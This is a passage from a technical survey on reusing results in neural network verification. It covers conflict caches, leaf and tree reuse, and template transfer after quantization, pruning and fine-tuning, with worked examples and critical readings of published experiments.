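The paper's own example shows the consequence. Its store contains the constraint y ≥ 1.1 because the query tests whether the output y can be that high. On each half of the region, a multiplier of 1 on this constraint certifies the bound y ≥ 1.1. The merge rule then turns this bound into a lemma for the whole region, which is false because y never exceeds 1.

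The lemma is safe to use within that query, since any counterexample would have to satisfy it. But suppose the next query is whether y can be −0.4 or less. The input x = 0 gives y = −0.5, so the answer is SAT, but a verifier that kept the lemma would return UNSAT. The theorem becomes correct if "every behaviour of the network" is replaced by "every counterexample to this query". A verifier can then reuse the lemmas for refinements of the query, but not for arbitrary new properties.

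The input region causes a similar problem for conflict clauses, and here it can produce a wrong answer even within a single query. Gokavarapu correctly limits a clause to the node that produced it in one lemma, but drops this limit in a later proposition and claims that the clause is valid for every model.

In the running example at e = 1.3, suppose the verifier splits the input region at x₁ = 0. On the left half, fresh bounds show that y is at most about 1.73, so the node closes before the verifier has fixed any phases. The conflict therefore contains no phases, and its clause is empty. A SAT solver treats an empty clause as a contradiction, so it would declare the whole query UNSAT, even though the input (1.3, 0) in the right half is a counterexample. The verifier can avoid this error by treating the choice of half as a decision with its own Boolean variable. The clause then rules out only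 counterexamples with x₁ ≤ 0.

PICID's bound tracing could record all of these conditions. It currently keeps only decisions in a conflict, because the bounds from the input region and the unsafe output region don't change during a query. A cache shared across queries would also have to store those bounds.

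## Carrying results through a sequence of queries on one network

A conflict remains valid for every refinement of the query that produced it, but may not hold for other queries. Elsaleh and colleagues built a cache that uses this rule and tested it on radius searches, input splitting and explanations. Other researchers store only how an earlier search divided the problem, and prove each piece again. This takes more computation per query, but it still works when the input region grows.

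### A pool of conflicts filed by query

Elsaleh and colleagues added their cache to Marabou. Each call to the verifier takes two extra arguments: an identifier for the new query, and a list of identifiers of earlier queries that it refines. The verifier then works as follows:

1. It collects the conflicts filed under the listed queries and gives the corresponding clauses to the SAT solver CaDiCaL.
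2. At each node of the search tree, it passes the phases fixed so far to the SAT solver.
3. If no choice of the remaining phases satisfies all the clauses, it closes the node.
4. Otherwise, some clause may have only one phase left that can satisfy it. The verifier fixes that phase without splitting, which is called a propagation.
5. If the node is still open, the verifier continues as usual. Whenever its own bounds close a branch, it files the phases fixed there as a conflict under the new query's identifier.

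For example, suppose the pool contains the conflict {3 active, 7 inactive, 9 active}, where the numbers are neurons. Once the search has made neuron 3 active and neuron 7 inactive, neuron 9 must be inactive. If the pool also contains {3 active, 7 inactive, 9 inactive}, neuron 9 can be neither active nor inactive, so the node closes. With enough conflicts, a single check in step 3 can close a subtree that an earlier query needed many splits to close.

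In the published procedures, the program that generates the queries also decides which earlier ones to list. A mistake in this choice can produce a false UNSAT. A safer cache would store each query's input and output regions with its conflicts and compare the regions itself. Comparing input boxes takes two comparisons per input.

Elsaleh and colleagues also added a feature to Marabou that they call push-pop. The solver keeps the encoded network in memory, adds each query's constraints on top, and removes them before the next query. This saves time even if the pool is empty, because the solver doesn't have to encode the network and start up again for every query.

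The table gives the results of their three experiments. The times, sizes and counts are averages per digit, query or image.

| Task | Cases | Without the cache | With the cache | Conflicts | Propagations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe radius, MNIST | 1,000 digits | 315.6 s, 160 finished | 233.5 s, 185 finished | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Input splitting, spacecraft docking | 491 queries | 84.1 s, 489 finished | 43.9 s, 491 finished | 7.9 | 1.7 |
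| Explanations, traffic signs | 70 images | 848.5 pixels | 844.2 pixels | 92.1 | 2.3 |

### Searching for the largest safe radius

The radius search is a binary search between a radius already proved safe and one known to be unsafe. A SAT answer lowers the upper end to the distance between the counterexample and the original image, which may be less than the tested radius. In the two-neuron network, a test at 1.5 might return the counterexample (1.28, −1.3), and the upper end would then drop to 1.3.

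If a query times out, both ends of the interval stay where they are. The search then tries a point a quarter of the way up the interval and, if that also times out, a point a quarter of the way down from the top. It then tries eighths, and so on. It does this to find radii that are easier to decide, since queries near the true threshold are usually the hardest.

Each query inherits conflicts from every earlier query at a larger radius. Those earlier queries all ended in SAT or a timeout, because an UNSAT answer would already have settled the smaller radii. A SAT query supplies conflicts only from the branches the verifier closed before it found a counterexample, and there may be none. A query that timed out supplies conflicts from every branch closed within the time limit. Only UNSAT queries produce conflicts that cover every case, and no later query inherits them.

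With the cache, the average time fell by 26%. The verifier finished 25 more digits but still ran out of time on 815 of the 1,000. It recorded about 13 conflicts for every propagation, so most stored conflicts probably had no effect on later queries.

### A valid conflict that saves no work

In the two-neuron network, a sound cache can fail to help. Suppose the search tests e = 1.3, splits on the first neuron and takes the inactive branch. The bound there is y ≤ 2.6, so the branch stays open and the verifier splits on the second neuron. With both neurons inactive, y is zero, so the verifier closes that case and stores the conflict {first inactive, second inactive}. With the second neuron active, it finds the counterexample (1.28, −1.3) and returns SAT.

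This is the only conflict that holds at e = 1.3, because every other combination of phases contains a counterexample. The query at e = 1.2 is a refinement, so it can inherit the conflict. When the verifier splits on the first neuron and takes the inactive branch, the SAT solver infers that the second neuron must be active, which counts as a propagation. But y is at most 2.4 on this branch in either phase of the second neuron, so the bounds would have closed the branch anyway. On the branch where the first neuron is active, the clause is already satisfied. The search tree has the same five nodes as before, and the verifier has spent extra time calling the SAT solver.

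Larger networks have a similar problem, because an inherited conflict by itself tends to save only one bounding step. A verifier stores a conflict when its bounds close a node with that combination of phases. In a refinement, the bounds at that node should be at least as tight, so it would normally close again without further splits. Inherited conflicts save more if several together rule out a whole subtree, or if a propagation near the root fixes a phase that the search would otherwise have to settle separately in many branches.

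The conflicts available from a larger radius also tend to be the easy ones. At e = 1.2, y can reach 2.4, close to the threshold of 2.5, in three of the four combinations of phases. At e = 1.3, all three contain counterexamples, so none can supply a conflict.

### How 1.7 propagations could halve the time

Input splitting produced the largest speed-up. Elsaleh and colleagues excluded the 189 spacecraft-docking queries that finished without a split, since there were no earlier results to reuse. For the other 491, the first attempt had a 5-second limit, and each further split multiplied the limit by 1.5. The search stopped after 1,200 seconds if it had not found an answer.

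Excluding the 189 queries barely affects the result. Each took at most 5 seconds, so including them would lower the speed-up from 1.92 to about 1.88 at worst, provided that recording conflicts did not slow them down.

The source of the speed-up is harder to explain. The cache saved 40.2 seconds per query with only 1.7 propagations, or about 24 seconds per propagation. That is longer than the time limit for any attempt before the fourth level of splitting.

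The time limits are one possible explanation. A piece that runs just over its 7.5-second limit is split into two, each of which can take up to 11.25 seconds and may be split again. A propagation that saves a fraction of a second can therefore avoid 22.5 seconds of work or more. The two queries that only the cached version finished contributed at most 2,400 of the roughly 19,700 seconds saved.

The number of propagations may also understate the conflicts' effect, because it excludes nodes that the SAT solver closed outright, which is how a group of conflicts could remove a whole subtree. It is also unclear whether the figure is an average per verification task, as Elsaleh and colleagues define it, or per attempt, as they describe it when discussing the result. A query that needed splitting took at least two attempts, so the total per query could be higher.

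The remaining possibility is push-pop. Input splitting turns one hard query into many short ones, so keeping the network in memory should help most there. Elsaleh and colleagues credit the whole improvement to conflict reuse, but they did not test a version that kept the network in memory without inheriting any conflicts, so their experiments don't separate the two effects. Running the cached version with an empty inheritance list for every query would separate them.

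### Inheriting conflicts in a search for explanations

The explanation search orders the pixels by estimated importance and tests whether it can free them in groups. If the query for a group returns SAT or times out, the search divides the group and tests a smaller part.

A query on the smaller part frees only some of the pixels that the failed query freed, so it is a refinement and can inherit the conflicts. A query on a different group cannot inherit them, because it frees pixels that the failed query held fixed. In that case the published pseudocode passes on no inheritance list. This is safe but discards some valid conflicts, because a failed query higher up may have freed both groups at once, and its conflicts still hold for each group separately.

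On the traffic-sign network, only 70 of the 1,000 images produced any conflicts that later queries could reuse, and Elsaleh and colleagues measured the cache's effect on those 70 alone. With the cache, the final explanations were 4.3 pixels smaller on average, or about 0.5%. The cache had more effect on how quickly the explanations shrank. For the first 20 seconds the two versions were about equal, with the uncached one sometimes slightly ahead because it spent no time recording conflicts. After that, the cached version usually had the smaller explanation, which would benefit a user who stops the search early.

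Elsaleh and colleagues store conflicts without checking which phases are necessary. The methods described earlier could shorten these conflicts, which would lead to propagations nearer the root. The current version uses conflicts only to close nodes and fix phases, but Elsaleh and colleagues also suggest using them to choose splits, for example by splitting first on neurons that appear in many conflicts.

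Another suggestion is to reuse other kinds of lemma. Davis and Wu, two members of the same group, later developed a source of such lemmas in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026). Their method derives facts about the phases of unstable neurons during a search by lookahead, which means trying out a decision to see what follows before committing to it. In the two-neuron network at e = 1.2, lookahead would show that both neurons must be active in any counterexample, which BICCOS learns by growing two small trees. Davis and Wu added their method to Marabou and α,β-CROWN and proved up to 34% more queries UNSAT. They derive the lemmas while solving a single query, but a lemma that holds for every counterexample to that query also holds for every counterexample to its refinements, so a pool could store it alongside the conflicts.

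### Restarting from the leaves of the last search

In some explanation searches, most queries do not refine the previous one, as conflict inheritance requires. FaVeX, an algorithm from *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026), keeps a set of pixels that it has already proved it can free. Each query frees that set plus one or more new pixels, and lets each free pixel change by at most a fixed amount. After an UNSAT answer, the next input region contains the last one. After a single pixel fails, the next query replaces it with a different pixel, so neither region contains the other. The new query is a refinement only when FaVeX halves a group that has failed.

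FaVeX therefore reuses the leaves of the previous search tree, storing each as the list of phases that lead to it. The next query computes fresh neuron bounds for its own input region and starts with the stored leaves as its open subproblems. It then bounds each leaf and splits those that remain unresolved. This is sound because the leaves of a search tree together cover every combination of phases, whatever the input region. De Palma and colleagues describe the method as a simplified version of IVAN, which reuses search trees after a change to the network.

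In the two-neuron example, suppose the verifier has stored the three leaves from e = 1.2 and the next query has e = 1.24. The verifier bounds each leaf again and gets y ≤ 2.48 every time, so it answers UNSAT after three bounding steps instead of five. At e = 1.3, the bound on every leaf is 2.6, so none closes. In the leaf where both neurons are active, the network is linear, and maximising y gives the real counterexample (1.3, 0). The verifier therefore answers SAT, whereas reusing the three conflicts from e = 1.2 would have produced a false UNSAT.

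Restarting from the leaves skips slightly less than half of the bounding steps if a fresh search would have built the same tree, because a binary tree with L leaves has L − 1 other nodes. The saving in time can be greater on a graphics processor. The verifier in FaVeX bounds up to 2,000 subproblems at once, so a restart can bound all the leaves in one batch instead of using a separate batch for each level of the tree.

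Restarting from stored leaves wastes work if the new query is easier. At e = 0.8, the root bound is 2.4 and a fresh search finishes in one step, but a restart from the three stored leaves takes three steps.

FaVeX limits this waste with several rules. If the last search left more than a set number of leaves, it discards them all and starts from the root. It also restarts from the root after a timeout when testing pixels one at a time, because the same leaves would probably lead to another timeout. After a timeout on a group of pixels, it goes back to the leaves from the query before the one that timed out.

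The published pseudocode has two errors that an implementation needs to correct. The loop that loads the stored leaves replaces the list of open subproblems on each iteration, so only the last leaf remains. When time runs out, the procedure has already taken the current subproblem off the open list, so it doesn't save that subproblem with the others. Either error leaves some combinations of phases unexamined and could produce a false UNSAT. The timeout error should not affect FaVeX, because its rules never reuse the leaves of a query that timed out.

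### What leaf reuse added to FaVeX

FaVeX also improves how it groups pixels and speeds up its search for counterexamples. It starts by testing large groups and halving those that fail, but once a single pixel fails, it tests all the remaining pixels one at a time. To search for counterexamples, it takes the input that came closest to changing the label in the previous query, holds the old pixels at their values in that input, and varies only the new ones. It tries 128 starting points in parallel.

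De Palma and colleagues added these features one at a time on a network with two layers of 50 neurons. The table gives the average time per explanation, in seconds, over 100 images.

| Version | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel at a time | 688.2 | 468.2 |
| Groups of pixels | 476.6 | 197.6 |
| Groups, with leaf reuse | 275.5 | 110.9 |
| Groups, with leaf reuse and the faster counterexample search | 55.4 | 25.1 |
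| Full FaVeX | 30.5 | 13.9 |

Leaf reuse made the search 1.7 times as fast on traffic signs and 1.8 times as fast on CIFAR-10. Adding the counterexample search sped it up by a further factor of 5.0 on traffic signs and 4.4 on CIFAR-10. The counterexample search also reuses information from the previous query, but only an input to start from, so this reuse cannot cause a wrong answer.

The full algorithm was about 16 times as fast as group testing alone on traffic signs, but leaf reuse accounts for only a small part of this speedup. Its share may be even smaller once the other features are in place. Raising the limit from 25 stored leaves to 500 reduced the full algorithm's time from 14.4 to 13.9 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 41.0 to 29.4 seconds on traffic signs. The published results don't include the full algorithm with leaf reuse switched off.

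Leaf reuse did not help on larger networks. De Palma and colleagues tested it on two convolutional networks, with about 24,600 and 230,000 neurons, using MNIST and CIFAR-10. Across the four combinations, adding leaf reuse to group testing changed the average time by between 1.4% slower and 0.6% faster. These averages come from only ten images for the smaller network and three for the larger one, so differences this small mean little. De Palma and colleagues suggest that with so many neurons to choose from, a split that helped one query is unlikely to help the next.

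Storing too many leaves slowed the full algorithm. On MNIST with the smaller convolutional network, it took 613 seconds per image with a limit of 25 leaves and 786 seconds with no limit. A cache for large networks should therefore keep few leaves or none.

The convolutional experiments also used a different definition of an explanation. A pixel whose query timed out stayed free in later queries instead of going back to its original value as it ordinarily would, although it still counted as part of the explanation. The input regions therefore grew after timeouts as well as after proofs, and the verifier found counterexamples that it would otherwise have missed. On MNIST with the smaller network, this change reduced the time from 2,690 to 613 seconds per image. Both figures include leaf reuse, so the reduction is not evidence that leaf reuse saves time.

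These results are not directly comparable with those of Elsaleh and colleagues. Both groups used traffic signs, but their networks differed, and Elsaleh and colleagues let each free pixel take any value.

### Reusing a whole tree in a radius search

A radius search can also reuse a search tree. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) write each query as an integer program that maximises the score of a wrong label relative to the correct one. They solve it with SYMPHONY, an open-source solver that can save its search tree and cuts, then restart from them on a similar problem.

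Besides the list of leaves, the restart reuses the multipliers from solving the linear program at each leaf. These multipliers give a bound that is a linear function of the right-hand sides of the constraints. If the new query changes only the right-hand sides, the solver can substitute the new values and get a valid bound for each leaf without solving the linear programs again. The weakest of these bounds holds for the whole query. This is the same calculation as rechecking a Farkas certificate, applied to the whole tree.

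Bosman and colleagues tested three MNIST networks, including the one that Elsaleh and colleagues used for their radius search. They restarted from an UNSAT query to solve another UNSAT query at a larger radius, a case where conflict inheritance cannot help. On the shared network, the average time over 648 pairs of queries fell from 730 seconds to 83. On the other two networks, it fell by 96% and 97%.

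Restarting from a SAT query to solve another SAT query at a smaller radius instead slowed the solver. The average time rose from 142 seconds to 731, and 116 of the 120 pairs became slower. This happened even though the smaller query is a refinement, so everything the solver learned at the larger radius remains valid. One likely reason is that the restarted solver begins with a large old tree, while a fresh search often finds the single counterexample it needs quickly. Bosman and colleagues point out that these queries were already fairly fast without a restart. A pool of conflicts avoids this problem because its clauses can remove branches but never add subproblems.

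The large speed-ups do not show how much a modern verifier would gain, because a slow baseline leaves more time to save. SYMPHONY is a general-purpose solver without the bound propagation or counterexample attacks that specialised verifiers use, and Bosman and colleagues say that their baseline is not state of the art. There is also less evidence than the 648 pairs suggest, because they come from only 118 UNSAT queries on at most ten images, and many pairs share a query.

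Reusing cuts may also be unsound, because, as Bosman and colleagues note, cuts from a smaller radius may not hold at a larger one. In these pairs UNSAT is already the expected answer, so a false UNSAT caused by an invalid cut would look like a speed-up. Restarting also solved 191 queries that had timed out when run from scratch, and these have no earlier answer to compare with. The paper reports running times and solver crashes but no check of the answers with another verifier.

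Bosman and colleagues also reused trees between different images at the same radius. Verification became faster for 150 of 231 pairs and slower for 30, and the average time fell by 82% to 96%, depending on the network. The input regions of two images generally don't contain one another, so conflicts from one image may be false for the other.

### Choosing between leaves and conflicts

A leaf and a whole-path conflict can contain the same list of phases, but in the next query the verifier can skip those phases if they come from a conflict and has to examine them if they come from a leaf.

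| | Conflicts | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| New query is a refinement | Valid, and can close branches without computing bounds | Usable, but the verifier must bound every leaf |
| Input region grows or moves | May be false | Usable, but the verifier must bound every leaf |
| Most useful earlier answer | Timeout, or SAT after a long search | UNSAT |
| Order of splits | Any | Continues the old order |
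| Deleting one stored item | Safe, but may be slower | Unsafe, because some cases go unexamined |
| Adding a wrong item | Can cause a false UNSAT | Safe, but adds work |

The last two rows affect how a cache should manage its memory. The cache can delete whichever conflicts seem least useful from a pool, but a list of leaves has to remain complete, which is why FaVeX discards the whole list when it gets too long. Replacing two leaves from the same split with their parent would instead shorten the list while still covering every case.

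A radius search could use both kinds of reuse, because a query can follow others at both smaller and larger radii. In the binary search on the two-neuron network, the query at 1.125 comes after an UNSAT answer at 1 and SAT answers at 1.25 and 1.5. It could start from the leaves of the query at 1 and inherit conflicts from the queries at the two larger radii. If a leaf contained all the phases of an inherited conflict, the verifier could close that leaf without computing a bound. Elsaleh and colleagues tested only conflict reuse, and De Palma and colleagues tested only leaf reuse, so neither study shows whether combining the methods would be faster than using the better one alone.

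## Verifying a network again after it has been changed

Developers often change a network after verifying it. They round its weights to fewer bits (quantization), remove small weights (pruning), retrain it on new data (fine-tuning), or repair it after someone finds a counterexample. Any of these changes can make old bounds and conflicts false, even if the input region and the property stay the same. A verifier can still use the old results as hints about where to split, or it can prove an old claim again with the new weights.

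Suppose fine-tuning raises the weight on the first ReLU's output from 1 to w in the two-neuron network at e = 1.2, where outputs of 2.5 or more are unsafe. The largest output is then 2.4w, at the input (1.2, 1.2). The property still holds at w = 1.03, where the maximum is 2.472, but fails at w = 1.1, where it is 2.64.

### Keeping the layers that did not change

A neuron's bounds depend only on the input region and the weights of earlier layers, unless the verifier used the property to tighten them. So if fine-tuning changes only the last layer, the hidden-layer bounds remain valid. In the example, both ReLU inputs still lie between −2.4 and 2.4, so the verifier only has to recompute the bound on y.

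Wei and Liu use this for networks that keep learning after deployment, such as one that predicts a vehicle's path and adapts to its driver. After each update, their verifier keeps the pieces of the input region from the previous run. For each piece, it checks whether the weights have changed by less than a margin within which the old proof remains valid. If they have, the old result still holds. Otherwise the verifier propagates the piece again, reusing the results for any layers before the first one that changed. Propagation took up to 99.4% of the running time in their experiments, so avoiding it could save a lot of time. They report speed-ups of up to 100 times, but that maximum covers changes to the input region as well as to the weights.

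One way to get such a margin is to treat each weight as a range. If both output weights in the example may lie between 0.96 and 1.04, the three leaves of the old search tree all give y ≤ 2.496, so one proof covers every update in that range. Wider ranges give looser bounds, and in a deep network the looseness builds up from layer to layer.

Proofs that store one set of values per layer, like those of Cheng and Yan, can also remain valid after fine-tuning. A verifier needs only a layer's weights to show that the layer maps its stored set into the next one, so it can skip the unchanged layers and check the others in parallel. The stored sets need some slack, because if each set is exactly the range that interval arithmetic gave for the old weights, a change that widens any neuron's range will fail the same interval check.

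### Starting from the old search tree

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that stores the tree of splits and restarts from its leaves. FaVeX later did the same for queries on one network. Restarting from the leaves remains sound after the weights change because the verifier computes a new bound for each leaf.

With w = 1.03, the three stored leaves of the example have upper bounds of 2.4, 2.472 and 2.472. All three close, so the verifier returns UNSAT after three bounding steps instead of five. With w = 1.1, the leaf where both neurons are active gives 2.64 at the input (1.2, 1.2). Running the network on that input confirms that it is a counterexample.

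The old and new networks must have the same ReLUs. Pruning that sets individual weights to zero meets this condition. If a developer deletes whole neurons, the verifier needs a table that matches old neuron numbers to new ones, and it must drop splits on the deleted neurons.

Ugare and colleagues also prove that the old leaves are enough if only the last layer changes and the change is small. Let m be the smallest margin by which any leaf proved the property, and η the largest Euclidean norm of the last layer's input. For a property about a single output, the old leaves are enough if the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes is below m/η. In the example, m is 0.1 and η is 2.4, so the limit is about 0.042. This limit is exact when only one weight changes. If both output weights rise by 0.04, the change measures 0.057 and the theorem does not apply, although y is still at most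 2.496.

### Removing splits that did not help

A search that starts from a stored tree can only make it larger. If the original verifier chose a poor split near the root, every later search inherits it. IVAN therefore scores each old split by how much it improved the bound, counting only the child that improved less:

score = min(L(left) − L(parent), L(right) − L(parent)),

where L is the lower bound on the safety margin. If the score is below a threshold θ, IVAN removes the split. It keeps the subtree under the child whose bound was closest to the parent's and discards the other subtree. The reasoning is that the split made little difference to that child, so the splits below it should work almost as well without it. The result is still a complete tree of cases, so the removal is safe.

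IVAN also averages the scores for each neuron over all the places where the verifier split on it. When it needs a new split, it ranks neurons by

αH + (1 − α)(average score − θ),

where H is the verifier's usual estimate of a split's value and α is between 0 and 1. In one of the paper's examples, verifying the changed network from scratch takes nine bounding steps. Starting from the old leaves takes five, and so does starting from the root with the new ranking. Starting from the reduced tree takes three.

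Removing a split can also add bounding steps, as it does on the two-neuron network. Splitting on the first neuron improved the bound on the inactive branch but left the bound on the active branch at 3.6, so the split scores zero. With any positive threshold, IVAN removes it and starts with a split on the second neuron. At w = 1.03, the branch where the second neuron is inactive closes, but the other has a bound of about 3.64, and the verifier still has to split on the first neuron. This takes four bounding steps, compared with three for the full set of old leaves. The first neuron's split scored badly because it helped only after the second neuron's phase was also fixed, and a score for a single split does not measure that.

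### How IVAN's speed-up fell as the weights changed more

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks with 16-bit and 8-bit integer weights, and on networks in which they changed every weight at random by up to 2%, 5% or 10%. The table gives the speed-up over a verifier that started from scratch.

| Network | Neurons | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2% noise | 5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
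| MNIST, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wide convolutional | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deep convolutional | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

At 10% noise, IVAN slowed verification on four of the five networks because the old splits no longer suited the new weights and the verifier still had to work through them. Ugare and colleagues argue that even 2% noise on every weight changes a network more than quantization, pruning or fine-tuning usually does. They give fine-tuning and repair as reasons for building IVAN, but they tested it only on networks with rounded weights or random noise.

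The paper's main result for these image classifiers is a geometric mean speed-up of 2.4. The ten quantization results in the table have a geometric mean of about 2.2, with 2.9 for 16-bit weights and 1.6 for 8-bit weights. The 8-bit figure is the better guide for a developer, because rounding to 16 bits barely changes a network.

Starting from the old leaves without removing any splits gave a mean speed-up of about 1.3, but it was slower than starting from scratch for the wide CIFAR-10 network with 8-bit weights. Starting from the root with the new ranking gave a mean speed-up of about 1.7. Reusing IVAN's information about which neurons to split on therefore helped more than reusing the tree itself. However, the ranking depends on a well-chosen threshold, θ. In tests on the fully connected MNIST network with 16-bit weights, the ranking alone gave no speed-up when θ was zero, while the full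 method still ran about 2.5 times as fast as the baseline.

A few hard queries account for most of the gain. On that network, 86 queries needed trees of five nodes or fewer, and IVAN reduced their total time only from 19.1 to 18.1 seconds. For the 12 harder queries that the baseline solved, the total fell from 160.4 to 22.8 seconds. The time for one of these fell from 75.5 to 1.7 seconds because IVAN shrank its tree from 345 nodes to 28. Without that query, the overall speed-up would have been about 2.7 instead of 4.4. There is even less evidence for the convolutional networks, because the baseline solved only one to ten hard queries for each combination of network and rounding.

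The gains were larger on the ACAS Xu networks, where the baseline splits the input region instead of phases. Total time fell by a factor of 9.5 with 16-bit weights and 3.1 with 8-bit weights. The paper's headline speedup of 3.8 for these networks is again a geometric mean, presumably over individual queries. These networks have only 300 neurons, but verifying their properties takes many splits. With 16-bit weights, the average tree had about 285 nodes, so there was more to reuse than on most of the image queries.

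The image baseline solves a linear program at every node with Gurobi, so each skipped node saves a lot of time. Ugare and colleagues tried Gurobi's own warm start, which starts from the earlier problem's solution, but the speed-up was insignificant. Bosman and colleagues got much larger gains from an integer programming solver, but they reused its whole search tree instead of a solution.

### Visiting the likeliest counterexamples first

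IVAN treats all the old leaves alike. If the change has broken the property, the verifier could finish much sooner by starting with a leaf that contains a counterexample. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Olive, which ranks the nodes of the old tree for this purpose.

The ranking uses a node's old bound and its depth. A leaf whose old bound proved the property by a small margin is more likely to fail after the weights change than one with a large margin. A deeper node has more phases fixed, so its relaxation is more accurate, and an apparent counterexample there is more likely to be real.

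In the two-neuron network, all three leaves had the same margin of 0.1, so Olive ranks them by depth. With w = 1.1, it puts the two deeper leaves first, and both contain counterexamples. Starting with the shallow leaf, where the first neuron is inactive, would waste a step because that leaf still closes. In the paper's own example, ordinary branch and bound needs six bounding steps to find a counterexample, IVAN needs three, and Olive needs one.

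One version of Olive always takes the most promising node. The other also tries less promising nodes, in case the new network differs so much from the old one that the ranking is misleading. Zhang and colleagues made 15 networks from five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using methods including pruning and quantization, and tested Olive on 1,445 queries about them. Olive clearly outperformed IVAN when a counterexample existed and performed about as well when the property held. This difference is expected, because a proof has to cover every leaf, and changing the order doesn't reduce the number of leaves.

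Some of this benefit may not depend on the old network. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), by Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, applies the same kind of ranking to a single query, with no earlier tree. Their tool, Oliva, ran up to 25 times as fast as existing methods on MNIST and up to 80 times as fast on CIFAR-10, and it again did best on queries that had counterexamples. Olive's published comparisons are with ordinary branch and bound and with IVAN. Measuring what the old tree contributes would require comparing Olive with a search that starts from scratch but visits its nodes in Oliva's order.

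### Moving templates to a rounded or pruned network

Incomplete verifiers have no search tree to keep, but they can keep templates. In *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022) present FANC, which builds templates on the original network and adapts them to each changed version:

1. Divide the image into square patches. Build a masked template at layer k for each patch, using a large provable ε but without scaling the box.
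2. Run the changed network on the original image as far as layer k. Widen each template until it includes a small box around the resulting values.
3. Check that the remaining layers of the changed network give only safe outputs for each widened template, and discard the templates that fail.
4. Propagate each new query through the first k layers of the changed network and test it against the remaining templates as usual.

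Steps 3 and 4 use only the new weights, so the method is as sound as building a template from scratch. The widening in step 2 is a guess, and step 3 detects any template that the widening makes too large.

A template with no margin left is unlikely to remain valid after the weights change. In the two-neuron network, the template that allows both ReLU outputs to reach 1.248 gives y ≤ 2.496 with the old weights but y ≤ 2.533 with w = 1.03, so FANC would discard it. The unscaled template, with ranges up to 1.2, gives y ≤ 2.436, also with w = 1.03, and remains valid. Ugare and colleagues similarly found that templates often worked on more networks when ε was slightly smaller than the largest provable value.

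Widening helps when the change shifts the neuron values for the original image, but not when the network has only become more sensitive. Suppose the first ReLU's input becomes 1.05(x₁ + x₂). At e = 0.6, its output can reach 1.26, just outside the unscaled template. But both ReLU inputs are still zero at the centre of the input region, (0, 0), so a small box around that point leaves the template's upper limits unchanged.

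Ugare and colleagues tested four networks trained to be provably resistant to patches, with 1,400 to 8,960 neurons. Depending on the network, between 28% and 85% of the templates remained valid after rounding. Widening raised the overall speed-up from 1.26 to 1.5. Building several templates per image made verification 1.04 to 1.27 times as fast, on average, as using a single template, because the others could still be used when some became invalid.

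### What the transfer itself saves

FANC ran up to 4.1 times as fast as DeepZ on quantized networks, with a median of 1.55. But much of this speedup comes from sharing templates among queries about the same image, which would speed up verification even if the network had not changed. Transferring the templates saves the time of building new ones. The following table separates the two effects for 2 × 2 patches and 8-bit weights. Times are in seconds per image, and the last column adds the building time to the time with transferred templates.

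| Network | DeepZ alone | Transferred templates | Building templates | Estimated total if rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 30.3 | 11.5 | 11.2 | 22.7 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34.3 | 25.6 | 6.9 | 32.5 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 78.3 | 69.2 | 26.5 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 149.8 | 117.1 | 31.6 | 148.7 |

On the fully connected MNIST network, the speed-up would fall from 2.6 to about 1.3 if the verifier rebuilt its templates. On the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, rebuilding them would make verification slower than using DeepZ alone. These estimates may be a little pessimistic, because templates built for the new weights would probably match more queries.

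A developer who verifies the original network and one rounded version has to spend time building the templates once. Ugare and colleagues measured speed-ups from 0.99 to 2.35 for the pair of networks across all the attacks and types of rounding they tried. The building time matters less as more versions share the templates.

Ugare and colleagues pruned networks by removing the smallest weights in steps of 10%, and verified each pruned version against patches. In the convolutional networks, they pruned only the fully connected layers.

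| Weights removed | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR-10, fully connected | CIFAR-10, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.80 | 1.50 | 1.87 | 1.41 |
| 50% | 2.77 | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.44 |
| 60% | 2.78 | 1.49 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| 70% | 1.09 | 1.48 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 80% | 0.97 | 1.36 | 1.27 | 1.40 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.16 | 1.31 |

On the fully connected MNIST network, the time with templates jumped from 10.6 to 26.3 seconds per image when pruning increased from 60% to 70%, almost as long as DeepZ needed alone. Templates that worked well on one version of a network could therefore save almost no time on the next.

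The speedup on the fully connected CIFAR-10 network declined steadily for a different reason. DeepZ alone became faster as more of the network was pruned, so the templates had less time to save. Its time without templates fell from 81.0 seconds with no pruning to 49.0 at 90%, while its time with templates hardly changed, going from 43.3 to 42.1 seconds.

FANC's quantization results apply only to networks that store rounded weights and convert them back to floating-point numbers before calculating. If a device also rounds the values passed between layers, it computes a different function, so a proof for the network with rounded weights doesn't automatically cover it.

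### Rechecking old branch proofs

Neither IVAN nor FANC keeps the proof that closed a branch. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which decide logical formulas that include arithmetic, do keep the lemmas they learn from one call to the next. But Ugare and colleagues point out in the IVAN paper that solvers such as Z3 and cvc5 support this only when the user adds or removes constraints. Changing a weight alters an existing constraint, so the solver has to remove the old equation and add a new one, and it loses every lemma that depended on the old equation.

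If the verifier stored Farkas certificates, it can try to repair them. In the two-neuron network with w = 1.03, the leaf where both neurons are active now has

y = 1.03(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2.03x₁ + 0.03x₂.

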